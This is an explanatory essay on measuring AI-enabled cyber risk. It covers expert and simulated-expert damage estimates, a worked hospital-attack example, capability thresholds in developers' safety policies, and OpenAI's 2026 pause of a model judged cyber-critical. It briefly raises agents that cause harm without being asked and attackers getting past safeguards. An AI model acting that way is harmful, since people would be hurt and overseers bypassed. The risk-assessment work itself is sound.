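Those estimates came from AI because experts were hard to find. The researchers approached 43, and the nine who agreed worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the rest, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five experts with different backgrounds. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack,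 were up to 70 percent lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total damage could be more than ten times as large with the human experts' numbers as with the simulated experts'.

The humans also disagreed among themselves, especially about quantities and more capable AI. A few very large losses pulled the average above the middle half of their simulated outcomes. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, perhaps without taking the baseline into account. The four main inputs contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would still leave the total uncertain.

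The finding about email fraud is plausible, but the indicators did little to establish it. Simulated experts supplied the estimates, and neither set of hacking problems tests whether a model can deceive anyone. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

They also assumed that every attacker had full access to the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders did nothing new in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates. But AI has improved greatly since October 2025, so the study's "current" figures describe weaker systems than attackers can use now.

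### An invented case

A simpler calculation shows how capability and control combine. Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack two hospitals a year, 5 percent of attacks succeed, and each success costs $10 million. The expected damage is:

50 × 2 × 0.05 × $10 million = $50 million a year

A developer then builds a model that is good at finding flaws in hospital networks. If anyone can use it without safeguards, the number of groups rises to 80, because some people who lacked the skill can now take part. Each group makes three attempts, 8 percent succeed, and the average loss rises to $12 million. If the developer restricts the model to trusted defenders but ten of the original groups get hold of it anyway, those ten become more dangerous and the other 40 carry on as before:

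| Situation | Groups | Attempts each | Success rate | Damage per success | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 50 | 2 | 5% | $10 million | $50 million |
| Open access | 80 | 3 | 8% | $12 million | $230 million |
| Leak: groups with the model | 10 | 3 | 8% | $12 million | $29 million |
| Leak: groups without it | 40 | 2 | 5% | $10 million | $40 million |

The leak therefore brings the total to about $69 million. The model is the same in both cases, but restricting it prevents about 90 percent of the increase.

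None of the four inputs more than doubles under open access, but together they multiply the damage by 4.6. Returning one input at a time to its old value shows which matters most. Reducing the number of groups to 50 lowers the damage from $230 million to $144 million, and so does reducing the success rate to 5 percent. Going back to two attempts lowers it to $154 million, and going back to $10 million per success lowers it to $192 million. The number of groups and the success rate therefore matter most, and equally, while the damage per success matters least. But restricting the model to ten groups lowers the damage more than reversing any one of these changes, because it limits all four at once.

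Newcomers account for a disproportionate share of the increase in expected damage. Giving the model to an existing group raises its expected damage from $1 million to $2.88 million a year, while a newcomer adds the full $2.88 million because it would not have attacked anyone without the model. The 30 newcomers account for $86 million of the $180 million increase.

An uncertain input can need research more than the most important one does. The success rate under open access, for example, might be 4 percent if hospitals also used AI to repair their networks and 16 percent if they didn't. The expected damage would then be between $115 million and $461 million, so a trial that narrowed this range would be worth more than a better estimate of a number the assessor already knows well.

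An average also doesn't show how bad the worst year could be. An expected loss of $50 million a year could mean five successful attacks in a typical year, or a 1 in 200 chance of a disaster costing $10 billion. A hospital system could plan for the regular attacks but might not survive the disaster. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles such extreme losses poorly, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance of damage above a certain amount.

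This calculation covers only people who choose to attack. For an agent that causes harm without being asked to, the assessor would replace the groups and their attempts with the number of times the agent runs and the chance of a harmful action on each run.

### Capability thresholds in safety policies

Most leading developers' safety policies base decisions on capability thresholds rather than expected damage. A threshold describes what a model would have to be able to do before the company must add protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies as of December 2025 and finds such thresholds in nine. The most common thresholds cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

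A threshold for weapons usually names the kind of person the model would help. The examples below concern biological weapons or the wider group known as CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear):

| Company and threshold | Whom the model helps | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
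| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI |
| Microsoft, High | An expert with a doctorate, or someone with a scientific or technical education | Meaningful help with a new threat for the expert, or a known one for the other person |
| G42, biological | Someone with only introductory experience of biology | Helping that person develop a biological weapon |

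None of these thresholds specifies how many such people exist, how many of them want to cause harm or how many will be able to use the model. Google DeepMind's threshold comes closest to an estimate of risk because it refers to expected harm, but the wording METR quotes gives no figure for "severe".

When a model crosses a threshold, the policies generally require the company to protect the weights against theft and to add safeguards before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release if a model reaches its High level, and during development as well if the model reaches Critical, the higher of the two levels. Meta's policy says the company will stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company can't reduce the risk.

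The law now requires some of this. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a policy that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. According to Jackson and colleagues, the law covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under the European code, developers are to define risk levels by capability and may add propensities and risk estimates.

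Companies revise these policies often. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, so METR's account of version 2.2 is out of date. Version 3.0 introduced regular reports that quantify the risk from all the company's deployed models. Version 3.1 clarified a threshold for AI that doubles the speed of AI progress, because readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Version 3.3, in force since May 26, changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the feared scenario more closely.

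### What happened when OpenAI reached a threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its highest cyber threshold, Critical. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't mention an attacker because the model could do the work alone.

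On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra met this definition. It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described further steps. The company had paused trial-and-error training of its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run remained on hold. Monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company also said it would revise its framework. OpenAI took these measures in response to both the threshold and the Hugging Face break-in.

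The episode shows the main advantage of thresholds. OpenAI could act within a day, on early results, without first estimating how many criminals might use Astra. It also didn't wait for proof of the capability, because failing to rule it out was enough. But OpenAI had prepared its response less well than the threshold that triggered it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had pointed out that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities.

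### Thresholds or numbers

A company can use a capability threshold to decide when to add protections, but not to judge whether those protections are enough. In the invented case, the model would cross the same threshold whether its developer published the weights or gave access to a few hospitals. Yet publishing the weights would add $180 million a year in expected damage, while giving the hospitals access would add $19 million if ten groups got in. Thresholds also tend to cover one skill at a time, but a model that is fairly good at both finding flaws and deceiving staff might be more dangerous than one that is excellent at only one of them.

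Thresholds also require subjective judgement, because people can disagree about whether help is "meaningful" just as they can about a probability. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Numbers make disagreements easier to find. If one expert expects 80 groups and another 500, they can look for evidence about that number instead of arguing about whether the AI model is "dangerous". Numbers also make errors easier to detect. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the rise never comes, the risk model needs revising. Murray and colleagues hope AI can eventually follow aviation, where American rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. But aircraft engineers can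 test parts repeatedly and study many years of flights, while AI assessors have little data on attacks and none on future models.

Without such data, a number may only reflect what people believe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued. If those 18 risks were independent, at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent likely. The risks overlap, so the experts' answers don't imply a figure that high, and combining them as if they were measured frequencies would be misleading. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of expert belief. Their definition of catastrophe also puts a million deaths in the same category as a financial loss of $100 billion.

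An estimate can be useful even when it is very uncertain. The National Research Council notes that even well-established assessments of natural and industrial hazards can be uncertain by a factor of three to ten or more. Suppose a regulator will accept up to $100 million a year in extra damage from the hospital model. If the estimates could be wrong by a factor of three either way, restricted access adds between $6 million and $56 million, which is within the limit. Open access adds between $60 million and $541 million, so the regulator can't be confident that it is acceptable. But if the estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, even restricted access might add $188 million, and the regulator couldn't be confident that either option is acceptable.

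A threshold is therefore better for deciding when to stop and take precautions, and an estimate is better for comparing them. The developer of the hospital model could keep it private as soon as it crossed a threshold, then use the estimate to decide who should have access. If experts disagreed too widely for the estimate to help, the developer should keep the restrictions until it had better evidence, since it can widen access later but can't recall published weights.

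### Errors that mislead

The most common error is to treat a test score as a measure of risk. A test of hacking skill mainly helps estimate the success rate. An assessor who raised that rate from 5 to 8 percent and changed nothing else would predict damage of $80 million under open access, about a third of the full estimate.

An old baseline can make a new model look either too dangerous or too safe. Suppose criminals already use earlier AI models and cause $150 million of damage a year. Releasing the new model would add $80 million, not $180 million. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 reveals gradual increases that a comparison with the previous model misses, but it can't show how much one more release adds. An assessor needs both comparisons, and the one with older tools is getting harder to make. Jackson and colleagues warn that as AI becomes part of ordinary criminal work, nobody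 will be able to observe how well attackers do without it.

An estimate that treats all attackers as average ignores which ones gain access to the model. In the invented case, all 50 groups had a 5 percent success rate. Suppose instead that ten skilled groups succeed 17 percent of the time and the other 40 only 2 percent. The average is still 5 percent, and the damage without the model is still $50 million. If the model has the same proportional effect on every group, a leak to ten unskilled groups raises the total to about $58 million, while a leak to the ten skilled groups, which are also the most likely to steal it, raises it to about $114 million.

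Finally, an assessor may assume that access will stay as the developer planned. Murray and colleagues suggest including the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but it is easy to do this wrongly. For example, because ten of the 50 original groups have the model, an assessor might multiply the open-access figure of $230 million by 20 percent and get $46 million. That is less than the damage without any model, because it leaves out the damage from the 40 groups that continue without it.

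Access also changes over time. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking skill by only four to seven months. If an open-weight model matched the hospital model after six months and criminals adopted it immediately, the year's expected damage would be about $150 million instead of $69 million, even if the developer's restrictions never failed. An estimate that assumes restricted access should therefore include a date after which it no longer applies.
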